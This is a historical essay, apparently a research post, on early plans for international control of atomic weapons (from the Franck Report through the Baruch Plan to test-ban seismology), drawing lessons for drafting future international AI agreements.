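In July 1944 Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped from occupied Europe, wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt warning of an arms race, which he thought only international control could prevent. He wanted a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. He also urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project while the war was still on. The memorandum is mainly an argument for starting to talk early. As Zaidi and Dafoe point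 out, Bohr gave no details about stages, verification, raw materials, or what to do with existing factories and weapons.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, a chemist who helped him run the research effort, wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They thought that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They recommended that the United States share scientific information with all countries but keep manufacturing and military details secret, and that an international organisation carry out inspections. They did not explain what the inspectors would look for or what would happen if they found a violation.

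A committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the metallurgist Zay Jeffries and including the physicist Enrico Fermi, wrote the Jeffries Report in November 1944. The report was mostly about peacetime research and industry. It argued that the United States should stay strong in nuclear research but could not rely on its lead for lasting safety. It called for educating the public about nuclear weapons and for an international authority with police powers over them, but left the design of that authority to others.

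In April 1945, thirteen days after Harry Truman became president, Stimson briefed him on the bomb. In a memorandum, Stimson predicted that the United States would probably have a bomb within four months, that it could not keep its monopoly indefinitely, and that the Soviet Union was probably the only other country able to start production in the next few years. He also wrote that control would require rights of inspection that no government had considered before. He arranged for a committee to advise on control rather than offering a scheme himself. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* records that Bush and Conant later put a memorandum on international relations before the committee.

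**The Franck Report, June 1945.** Seven scientists at Chicago, including Szilard, wrote the closest thing to a blueprint before the first test. Under their chairman, the physicist James Franck, they opposed a surprise attack on Japan because it would destroy the trust that an agreement needed, and proposed to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They then compared two ways to control uranium:

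- An international body could ration the ore so that no country had enough for weapons. This would be simpler to check but would also prevent the large-scale use of nuclear power.
- Countries could mine and use as much as they liked, but inspectors would account for every pound. Producers might also have to mix the purified material with other forms of the same element, which was meant to make it useless for bombs but still good for power stations.

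This mixing, called denaturing, does not work, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, though American planners still believed in it in 1946. Franck's committee also left out voting rules and any plan for handing over American bombs and factories.

In eleven months, the proposals went from a general appeal for openness to a choice between two systems of uranium control. Most of that progress came from people who knew how to make bomb material, which suggests that an earlier planning group with the same knowledge could have got at least this far. Policy makers' positions were harder to predict than the physics. In December 1944 Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to make a real concession, such as liberalising at home, before the United States shared atomic information. In June 1945 he was willing to accept international control itself, or a settlement in Eastern Europe, as the concession. By the time of the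 first test in July, he wanted to force Soviet liberalisation as a condition of any cooperation, so a plan that suited him in June would have needed rewriting a month later.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1913 | A war with atomic bombs begins in 1956 | The United States used two in 1945 |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
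| Franck's committee, June 1945 | Other countries need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even | The Soviet Union needed four years for its first bomb and ten for a hydrogen bomb |
| Leslie Groves, from November 1945 | The Soviet Union usually needs twenty years in his estimates | It needed less than four |

Bush and Conant predicted the timing well. The Soviet test came four years and eleven months after their memorandum, or four years and one month after the first American test. They were partly lucky, because Soviet spies had obtained the American design. The date therefore does not prove that Bush and Conant judged Soviet science and industry correctly. Other countries generally took longer to catch up. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, did not test its own until October 1952.

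The Franck committee's forecast is most accurate if drawing even means having the same type of weapon, because the Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons than the United States after ten years.

Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, knew better than almost anyone how difficult it was to build a bomb, but his estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need was about five times too long. He had seen how much money and organisation the project took, and doubted that a country ruined by war could match it. But Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet GDP was roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Spread over four years, a project of that size would have taken less than 2 percent of national output each year, which is a lot for a poor country but which a frightened government could afford.

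Groves also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's nuclear fuel. In September 1944, he predicted that they could control 90 percent of high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. By December 1945, he claimed they controlled 97 percent of uranium output and 65 percent of the thorium supply. These figures described the existing market, but a government that badly wanted uranium could mine poorer ore at almost any cost, as the Soviet Union did at home and in the parts of Europe it occupied. Bush and Conant had already warned that a monopoly was impossible. This example is a caution for current proposals to control AI chips through a few manufacturers, although a chip factory is much harder to copy than a mine.

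The experts were also right about the arms race. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. They were less accurate about what the race would lead to. Bohr saw international control as the only solution, and many others expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in any future major war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though that may be largely due to luck.

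### What secrecy prevented

Most of the people who might have planned for international control did not know the bomb was being built. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to reveal information about the bomb to others without each other's consent, according to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy. Roosevelt therefore needed Churchill's consent before he could approach Stalin, as Bohr wanted him to.

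Churchill did not. In September 1944, he and Roosevelt signed a short agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project in order to reach an agreement on control, insisted on "the utmost secrecy" (Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944)), and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Roosevelt showed this agreement to none of his advisers. Within a day of its signing, Bush and Conant told Stimson that the government needed to release some information, unaware that the president had just decided against it. On 22 September, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had recently come to the president with worries about how to handle the bomb after the war, and that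 Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter meant.

Bush and Groves met the next morning and discussed how Bohr, the best-informed advocate of international control, had got in touch with Frankfurter, and whether Bohr could be trusted with secrets (Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944)). Two days later, in another memorandum reprinted by Atomic Archive, Bush told Conant he was disturbed that Roosevelt had settled post-war atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the question. He thought the president had considered the matter "only part way through".

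The government did allow some planning for after the war. A committee under the physicist Richard Tolman considered how the United States could keep a vigorous nuclear programme, and recommended a peacetime version of the wartime research office, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. This was acceptable because it required no contact with anyone who didn't already know the secret.

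Secrecy also affected the United Nations. Delegates from fifty countries began writing its charter in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, the day Stimson briefed Truman, and signed it three weeks before the first test. Hardly any of them knew about the bomb when they gave the great powers a veto in the Security Council, so they could not consider what the veto would mean for atomic weapons.

The Soviet government had known about the Manhattan Project since 1942, as Bohr was aware. Secrecy therefore hid the project from American diplomats, members of Congress and the public more effectively than from Stalin. It also protected bad forecasts from scrutiny, such as Groves's confident estimate that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. One of his main reasons was his attempt to buy up uranium, but he treated that as a state secret, so people who heard the estimate could not examine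 that reason.

Secrecy about how to make a bomb was reasonable during a war against Germany, which had its own project. But a dozen diplomats, lawyers and engineers with security clearances could have worked on control in secret from 1942. They could have compared systems of uranium control, discovered that denaturing does not work, and drafted inspection rules before the San Francisco conference. They could not have found out what Stalin would accept, though, and Roosevelt might well have ignored them.

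Nobody asked for the five documents, the earliest of which came a year before the first test, and none was a full plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first detailed American plan, dates from March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. It was written in a hurry after the bomb had been used, so its failure cannot show that plans written many years ahead fail. The aviation schemes are a better test of that claim, and they mainly show that a detailed plan achieves little when the governments that would have to adopt it don't want it.

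## Why the first attempt at nuclear control failed in 1946

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, people without security clearances could also think about how to control atomic weapons. Over the next sixteen months, American officials wrote four plans for international control, the Soviet government wrote one, and a United Nations commission endorsed a version of the American proposal, but none of this led to an agreement. The lessons for Dafoe and for the people who want early drafts depend on whether the plan, the experts or the two governments were at fault.

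### From Hiroshima to the Moscow conference

Henry Stimson made the first serious proposal after Hiroshima in September 1945, just before he retired as secretary of war. He suggested a covenant to the cabinet. The Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development, and the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that he had not thought about safeguards or punishments. Some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb.

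In polls that month, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Domestic pressure still led Truman to commit the country to the principle of international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

In November Vannevar Bush proposed to reach that goal in three stages:

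1. The United Nations would set up an agency to spread scientific information, and scientists would get free access to basic research.
2. UN inspections would begin, and countries would gradually exchange information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how.
3. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

These stages protected the United States, which would keep its bombs until inspectors had seen what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory first and trust the Americans to disarm later. Only the United States had the bomb, so any order of steps would have left one country exposed for a while. Every later plan had a version of this problem.

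Byrnes adopted a modified version of the plan after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. A committee under two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, rewrote it for a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December. Their version allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete, which might have obliged the United States to reveal know-how while inspections were still patchy. Byrnes then left key passages about stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. Byrnes had also excluded powerful sceptics in Congress from policymaking, and they undermined the policy.

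According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda and surprised Byrnes by agreeing to a UN commission. They insisted on one change, that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where most members were closer to the United States. This meant that no plan could get through the United Nations without Soviet consent.

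### Seven weeks of drafting

The United States now needed a proposal. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. The committee handed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb; and three executives, from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. Groves had tried to get his own technical advisers appointed instead.

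The consultants worked from 23 January to 16 March and produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, it was the most detailed American plan for control. The consultants recall in it that they started far apart and expected only to list alternatives, but agreed on the essentials of a plan after a month of studying the facts together.

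The consultants agreed above all that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium. If countries ran such reactors themselves, inspectors would have to prove that no plutonium was going into bombs, and each country would have a strong motive to cheat in case its rivals did. The consultants therefore wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own everything dangerous. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever the ore was meant for.

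The Acheson-Lilienthal Report counted an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium from it, and building the weapon.

| Activity | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority |
| Separating uranium-235 and making plutonium | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
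| Large power reactors running on treated fuel | Countries and companies, under licence and some supervision |
| Small research reactors running on treated fuel | Countries and companies, under licence |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone |

The Authority would do research on explosives so it would be the first to know if somebody found a new way to make a bomb. The consultants thought a body that only policed others would soon fall behind the technology and attract weaker staff. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors mainly to give advice, and would learn more that way than an inspector could. If the Authority suspected a secret plant, it might ask the International Court for access.

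The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them. The consultants proposed to spread the plants so that no country would gain much by seizing its share. If the Soviet Union took over the plants on its soil, the United States could do the same, and neither would be ahead. This was a large US concession, because a breakdown would leave the Soviet Union with plants it did not have in 1946.

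The plan was least complete on the transition to international control. Acheson's committee expected the Authority to take control of raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs, but the committee let the American government decide when. The plan also did not settle whether the existing bombs would go to the United Nations or be scrapped. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, since supporters of control disagreed about it.

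### Denaturing

The distinction between dangerous and safe reactors depended on denaturing, which meant mixing another material into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, as Franck's committee had suggested. The added material would be another isotope, or form, of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, so a country that wanted a bomb could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry. It would need a separation plant like the huge one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller.

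Denatured fuel made the plan easier to accept, because countries and companies could get it from the Authority and run power stations on it. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt generated this way would require about one kilowatt in the Authority's own reactors, which would make the fuel, so about half of all nuclear power could be generated outside the Authority. They also thought a country that seized the fuel from one large licensed reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

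The government published the report on 28 March. Twelve days later, the State Department (1946) had to issue a clarification by twelve scientists and officials from the bomb project. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the five consultants, signed it. They wrote that for some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but would not prevent a country from making one. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs. If it might already have such a plant, nobody should count on even one year's warning.

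Barnard and colleagues had said in the original report that a country could undo denaturing with enough effort, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. Even so, they relied on this speculative technique to decide what countries could safely own. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants could plausibly have foreseen that the technique would fail.

These were the best-informed people available. They had unlimited access to the facts, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and wrote only three months before the negotiations opened. If they could get something this basic wrong, a drafter writing ten years ahead should expect to do worse. However, physicists had believed in denaturing since at least June 1945, and critics exposed its weakness within two weeks of the plan's publication. People who want draft agreements now could reasonably cite this as a reason to publish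 early.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He appointed as advisers friends who knew little about atomic energy.

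Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its role and added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left penalties out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different one.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Reveal enough information to discuss the plan | Survey uranium and other resources, including Soviet ones | Ban atomic weapons |
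| American bombs | The United States decides when to stop making them | The United States gives them up after control is in place | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | Private companies can run them, under licence or inspection | No international control |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift and certain, perhaps including atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto remains |

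Baruch's survey would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking for both pieces of information before deciding whether to continue. The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

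Neither side changed its position much in the following six months. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. That autumn Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York but then attacked the plan, and Baruch personally, before the General Assembly.

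On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Kihss's New York Herald Tribune story, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), the report contained principles for a control and inspection agency, including Baruch's ban on vetoing punishments. The report was a recommendation to the Security Council, so the vote was not binding. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Council itself, and the Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, but the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows that this was the date of the letter sending the report to the Council.

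The Soviet Union could have vetoed the report in the Council, but the process never reached that point. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts that the Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission wrote two more reports and admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test.

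### Flaws in the plan

The plan had defects besides denaturing. The consultants assumed that rich uranium deposits were few enough for one body to control. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in a Los Alamos magazine, prospectors had found so much uranium by the 1950s that owning the world's mines was no longer workable. If governments had adopted the plan, the Authority would have had to redesign its main safeguard within about ten years.

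Baruch's changes made agreement less likely, and the dispute over the veto was mostly pointless. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that a veto would hardly matter once a great power had broken the treaty, because the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

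A better plan could have avoided most of these mistakes. If denaturing failed, for instance, the Authority could have run the power reactors itself, though it would then have owned part of the electricity supply in every member country. But the Soviet government complained about other things. On the evening of the vote, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home Gromyko's main objections. He wanted the control system inside the Security Council, regarded the proposals on the veto as a revision of the UN Charter, and insisted on prohibiting atomic weapons first. A drafter could have met the first two objections by conceding on the veto. Meeting the third would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it had any assurance about the Soviet programme, which it would not do.

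### What the experts did not know

Oppenheimer was indispensable to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The other consultants knew little or nothing about how the bomb worked when they started, so he taught them and then took the lead in drafting. Without a physicist, they could not have divided the technology into dangerous and safe parts. This is good evidence for Dafoe's view that a few competent people matter a great deal when a plan has to be written. But Oppenheimer also proposed denaturing, and none of his colleagues could correct him.

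Most American officials were badly informed even about their own country's weapons. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. When Lilienthal told Truman in 1947 how few bombs there were, the president was visibly shocked.

Their estimates of the Soviet programme were worse. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In March 1946, Acheson's committee sent Byrnes a letter expressing "serious doubt" that any country other than Britain or Canada could manage a programme intensive enough to produce atomic weapons in five years. Even Bush and Conant signed it, although they had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years and five months after the letter.

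This overconfidence made a deal look less urgent. If Truman had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, he might have offered more to prevent it, but he might also have considered attacking. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a more alarming and better-informed picture of the Soviet programme would have made a preventive strike more realistic, and several American generals already favoured one. Better intelligence would therefore not necessarily have made an agreement more likely.

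The consultants also lacked political expertise. None of the five was a diplomat, and they explicitly left aside what other countries would accept. Wu lists overreliance on a technical plan and inattention to Soviet requirements among the distinctive features of the American approach. The lack of political expertise mattered more than the error about denaturing, but even someone who understood Soviet requirements probably could not have met them.

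### The scientists and the White House

About thirty of the scientists who had built the bomb went to Washington between October and December 1945, where they gave interviews and lobbied officials. They argued that there was no single "atomic secret" to protect, because the basic science was already public and the hard part was industrial. Their campaign helped make international control respectable, and many of their ideas entered the Acheson-Lilienthal Report through Oppenheimer.

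Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians would run the American atomic programme. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, scientists spent far more energy on that fight in 1946 than on analysing the plans for international control. The fight also divided them, since Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported a bill that most younger scientists opposed. News of a Soviet spy ring in February then made scientists with foreign contacts look like a security risk.

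When Truman appointed Baruch, the scientists were unprepared and had no effective response. They were not part of the small group around the president that made such decisions. Oppenheimer was a national hero with plenty of public credibility, but he had ruined his chances of influencing Truman in October 1945, when he told the president he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy.

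Better access might have protected the original plan from Baruch. Truman soon regretted appointing him, but had done so because Congress would have to accept any agreement. A delegate the scientists liked better might have presented a fairer plan in New York but failed to persuade Congress, and Stalin would still have had to agree.

### What Truman and Stalin wanted

Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. After August 1945 he committed fully to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Stalin also had defensible reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have located Soviet atomic plants for American bombers, and the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, which would have supervised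 the Authority.

The American government wanted to keep its bombs for as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible. It was bringing its troops home and believed it could not defend Europe without the bomb. Many officials also thought that the nuclear monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up what hope it had in control and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

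Better drafting could not easily have resolved this conflict. The United States could not have been sure of Soviet compliance without monitoring strict enough to expose the Soviet Union to attack. Quarrels over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey made each government less willing to take the first risk.

Oppenheimer reached a similar conclusion. In January 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part" of the explanation for the failure. He also blamed his own government for relying on UN forums with little power instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. In 1947 he had asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

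### More causes than necessary

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conflict of interests alone had a 95 percent chance of preventing agreement, and that the flawed plan, the gaps in expertise and the scientists' poor access to the president each had an independent 30 percent chance of doing so. The chance of agreement would then have been about 1.7 percent. Fixing those last three problems completely would have raised it only to 5 percent. But if the two governments' interests had been compatible, the same fixes would have raised it from 34 percent to 100 percent.

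So 1946 gives little reason to think that either kind of preparation would have been enough. It is also little guide to how much preparation helps when governments do want an agreement, because that situation never arose.

The finding is in tension with Dafoe's own 2020 essay, which argued that the outcome depended on details of diplomacy and personality that no planner could have known. If the failure was overdetermined, those details mattered less. Baruch's vanity and Byrnes's mistakes shaped which proposal reached the United Nations and how the talks broke down, but different men would probably have failed too. The conflict of interests was also easier to foresee than the personalities involved. In 1944, Bush and Conant had already warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union.

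The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gives some support to the case for drafting agreements in advance. Five men wrote it in seven weeks, and before the end of the year ten countries had voted for principles derived from it. Having a text ready gave the five men a great deal of influence over what governments discussed, but none over whether Stalin would sign, and Baruch could still rewrite the parts he disliked.

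Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case. They list changes that might have led to control, including a less expansionist Soviet Union, equal military strength on both sides, and leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race. They mention a historian who speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Experts could have done nothing about most of these, but credible advisers can sometimes make leaders more afraid of an arms race. Groves instead used his credibility to reduce that fear.

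### What survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, Atoms for Peace. The United States would share some of its nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons, and an international agency would regulate and distribute nuclear material. The proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957.

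Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority. It kept the ideas that an international body should watch nuclear materials and that controlling them works better than trying to keep the science secret. It also needed expert staff, as the consultants had expected, and its inspectors still train at Los Alamos. But the IAEA did not take over the world's uranium mines or nuclear plants, and disarmament became a distant goal.

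The consultants had concluded that inspecting reactors in national hands could give no reasonable security, but governments later gave the IAEA essentially that job. The consultants' worry was partly justified. India and Pakistan, for example, received help with peaceful nuclear energy and later built bombs. Still, inspections became more useful than the consultants expected, because outsiders could later detect some nuclear activity without entering a country, using satellites, air sampling and seismic sensors that nobody could have written into a plan in 1946.

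## Other agreements prepared years ahead

Agreements that governments signed after years of groundwork are a better test of preparation than the Baruch Plan. Some of that groundwork produced draft texts, and some produced methods, trained people or ideas.

### The post-war institutions

The best evidence for early drafting comes from the Bretton Woods agreements of 1944, which set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. In December 1941, a week after Pearl Harbor, the US treasury secretary asked his adviser Harry Dexter White how to create an international currency after the war. White wrote an outline within about two weeks and a full draft by the next spring. In Britain, the economist John Maynard Keynes was already working on a rival plan, which began as a response to German propaganda about a new economic order in Europe.

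Keynes wanted a clearing union in which countries could run overdrafts in a new international unit. The United States expected to be the main lender and preferred White's fund, because each member would pay in a fixed amount and could lose no more than that. The IMF's design follows the American plan much more closely than the British one. In *Why White, Not Keynes?*, Boughton (2002) argues that the United States' greater wealth was only part of the reason.

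White's draft changed a great deal before anyone signed it. Mikesell (1994), an economist who worked under White, recalls in his memoir *The Bretton Woods Debates* that the April 1942 version would have let the fund veto a member's banking or price policies if they upset that member's balance of payments. Members would also have had to start cutting tariffs within a year and ask permission to subsidise exports. Later versions dropped these powers. An American committee from several departments revised the plan and discussed it with foreign officials in 1943, and in April 1944 experts published a joint statement of principles.

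More than 700 delegates then met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, for three weeks in July, and adopted essentially White's plan, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). They mostly settled legal wording, organisation and the size of each country's quota. American, British and Canadian delegates quickly rejected most motions that contradicted the joint statement. Mikesell thinks the issues were too complex for 44 countries to negotiate from scratch.

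But having a draft was not enough. The British and American governments first tried to negotiate trade and got stuck, because the State Department wanted free trade while the British cabinet wanted to protect employment and was reluctant to give up preferential trade within the empire. Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, credits Treasury economists on both sides with moving the talks to money, a subject on which the economists largely agreed. He thinks American power explains why the post-war economy was open, but not why its rules left governments room to pursue full employment, which he attributes to the economists' shared ideas.

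This account supports Dafoe's view as much as the drafters'. The same people kept revising the text for two and a half years, so it was never tested without them. They also misjudged what the agreement could do. White designed the fund and bank largely for the financial chaos he expected right after the war, but by 1944 officials knew the two institutions could not meet the needs of that period. Britain accepted the agreement on condition that it receive a large American loan or grant, and the IMF could not operate fully until Europe had recovered with help from the Marshall Plan.

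The United Nations was also planned years ahead. State Department officials under Leo Pasvolsky began in earnest in 1942 and had draft charters the next year. In the autumn of 1944, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of the structure at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They could not agree on how far the veto should extend, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945. The San Francisco conference added an article on self-defence and chapters on colonial territories, but kept the main organs and the special position of the great powers.

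The UN's planners could learn from the League of Nations, whose council normally needed unanimity, so any member could block a decision. They limited the veto to five countries. The governments sponsoring their work were also fighting a war together and had to keep cooperating to win it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have no such alliance to support it.

### Forty years of work on a test ban

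In 1958, governments began studying how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1996 they signed a comprehensive one. A test in the air or the sea is fairly easy to detect, but a deep underground explosion may be detectable only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Verifying a ban therefore requires telling explosions from earthquakes.

Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to decide whether a nuclear test ban could be monitored (Scoville, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account). They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that reliable coverage of small explosions would require about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160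 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs.

This system was supposed to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest. The experts left open whether such visits would be automatic or subject to a veto.

The two governments also disagreed about what the conference was for. The Soviet government thought it had agreed to a technical formality before an inevitable treaty and included a senior diplomat in its delegation. The American government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible and sent scientists with three junior diplomats as observers. Scientists can estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but whether a country can tolerate that number is a political question.

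Further research made agreement harder. In January 1959, American negotiators reported that new tests showed detection was more difficult than the experts had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, but the true number was about zero.

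The negotiators came close to writing another error into a treaty. In early 1960, both sides were willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. American experts converted magnitude (m) into explosive yield (Y, in kilotons) with this formula:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

A magnitude of 4.75 then means a yield of about 19 kilotons. But seismic waves travel differently through different rock. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists later found:

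m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The same seismic magnitude turned out to mean about 10 kilotons at the American site in Nevada but only 2.5 at the Soviet site. A limit that looked equal would have let the United States test bombs four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. A large Soviet chemical explosion gave an early clue in March 1960 by producing surprisingly strong waves, but Latter did not believe the Soviet account of it. A cap on training compute could be unequal in a similar way if one country's developers had much better algorithms.

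### Two drafts on the same day

On 27 August 1962, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two draft treaties. One would have banned all nuclear tests and set up an international commission, new monitoring stations and inspections. The other, much shorter, would have banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union rejected both.

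Two months later, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a partial ban. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans briefly tried for a complete ban, and then the negotiators took up the short draft. By 25 July they had a treaty that Richards and Zavales call virtually identical to that draft.

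This is the clearest example of a text prepared before a policy window opened. It had been ready for eleven months and needed almost no revision. But it was short, which suggests that governments could also have written it during the window. The drafters had left out inspections, the hard problem that the longer draft was meant to solve.

Both sides had moved closer on inspections after the Cuban missile crisis. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested sealed automatic seismographs at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from both blocs, a form of track-two dialogue. The Soviet government officially proposed the devices within months. By early 1963, the United States wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, down from 20, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

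Better seismology might have closed that gap. In 1963, seismologists found that earthquakes usually produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose other waves are about as strong. This became a reliable way to tell the two apart, but too late for the negotiations. If American officials had had the method five years earlier, they could have asked for fewer inspections. President Kennedy would still have had to persuade a sceptical Senate to approve a complete ban, and both countries' weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing.

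### Vela and the seismologists

The doubts of 1959 at least led to more research funding. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, more than twenty times the existing budget, and the government did, through a programme called Vela. Vela's research became the technical basis for all later American test-ban negotiations, according to *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*. The programme also paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs, whose data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

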